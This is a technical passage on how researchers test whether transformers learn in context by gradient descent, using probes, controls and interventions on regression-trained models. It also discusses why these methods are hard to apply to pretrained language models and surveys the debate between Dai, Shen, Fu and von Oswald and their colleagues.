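A probe is a small model trained to recover some quantity from a network's internal activity. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek and colleagues first compared transformers' outputs with those of known algorithms. One gradient step fitted one-layer transformers best, though not well. Ridge regression best fitted those with two to four layers, and least squares those with eight or more. The researchers then probed a transformer trained on four-dimensional regression. The probes could recover the sum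 Σ yx from around layer 7 and the least-squares weights from around layer 12. A nonlinear probe worked better than a linear one.

A flexible probe might compute these quantities itself, so Akyürek and colleagues added a control. They trained another transformer on tasks that all had the same weight vector, which left nothing to learn from the examples. Probes were significantly worse at recovering Σ yx from this network, which makes it more likely that the first transformer computed the sum itself. But one gradient step, ridge regression, least squares and Newton–Schulz all use Σ yx, so finding it does not distinguish them. A more selective probe would look for something that only one candidate computes, such as the slope 1.75 in the small example.

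**Interventions.** A probe can also find information that the network never uses. An intervention avoids this problem by changing an internal quantity and checking whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Suppose we could double the labels inside a network when its slope estimate is 1.5. Gradient descent would continue from 1.5 to 2.75 and end at 3.375. Newton–Schulz would multiply its finished estimate of the inverse, 0.1875, by the new sum of 20 and end at 3.75. Doubling the labels in the input gives 3.75 for both, so only the internal change distinguishes the two procedures. In a real network, it is difficult to find where the labels are stored and to change them without disturbing anything else.

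### Pretrained language models

None of this transfers easily to a language model trained on ordinary text. Such a model has no exact polynomial to extract, because it uses softmax attention and layer normalisation. Even a network of 12 linear attention layers and nothing else would reach degree 531,441. The smallest GPT-2 model represents each token by 768 numbers, which gives 76 million monomials of degree three for one token and one output.

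A more basic obstacle is the lack of a reference polynomial. In regression, x, y and the loss are given. When a prompt contains a few sentences with their translations, it isn't clear which internal quantities would correspond to x and y, or which loss the model would be reducing. The regression networks were also trained only to learn new rules from examples, whereas a language model is trained to predict text, and the examples in its prompt may mainly indicate which familiar task the user wants. That would be closer to Turnbull and Simon's memorising solution, which weighs known tasks by how well they fit, than to a gradient step from zero.

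Researchers disagree about whether language models learn in context by gradient descent, and Fu and colleagues summarise the two sides. Dai and colleagues concluded from experiments on language tasks that in-context learning behaves similarly to fine-tuning by gradient descent, whereas Shen and colleagues argued that real language models do not learn in context this way. To support their case, Dai and colleagues also rewrite attention so that the value-key products of the examples appear as an update to a weight matrix. This rewriting is correct for linear attention with any weights, including random ones, so it cannot show that a trained model has learned to optimise anything. Their case therefore depends on the experiments, and similar behaviour is the weakest of the three kinds of agreement.

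*Context Collapse* (2026) still explains in-context learning by updates "analogous to gradient descent", but the evidence it cites comes from transformers trained on regression. Von Oswald and colleagues, who proposed gradient descent as a general hypothesis for transformers, were more cautious. They expected their findings on linear attention to explain only a limited part of a complex process. Even for regression, the results of Fu and colleagues count against plain gradient descent in deep softmax transformers.

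One can test some of the hypothesis's predictions without comparing coefficients. A gradient step on all examples at once gives the same answer whatever order the examples are in, but a language model's answers often depend on that order. This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, but it doesn't rule out online gradient descent, which processes one example at a time and so also depends on their order.
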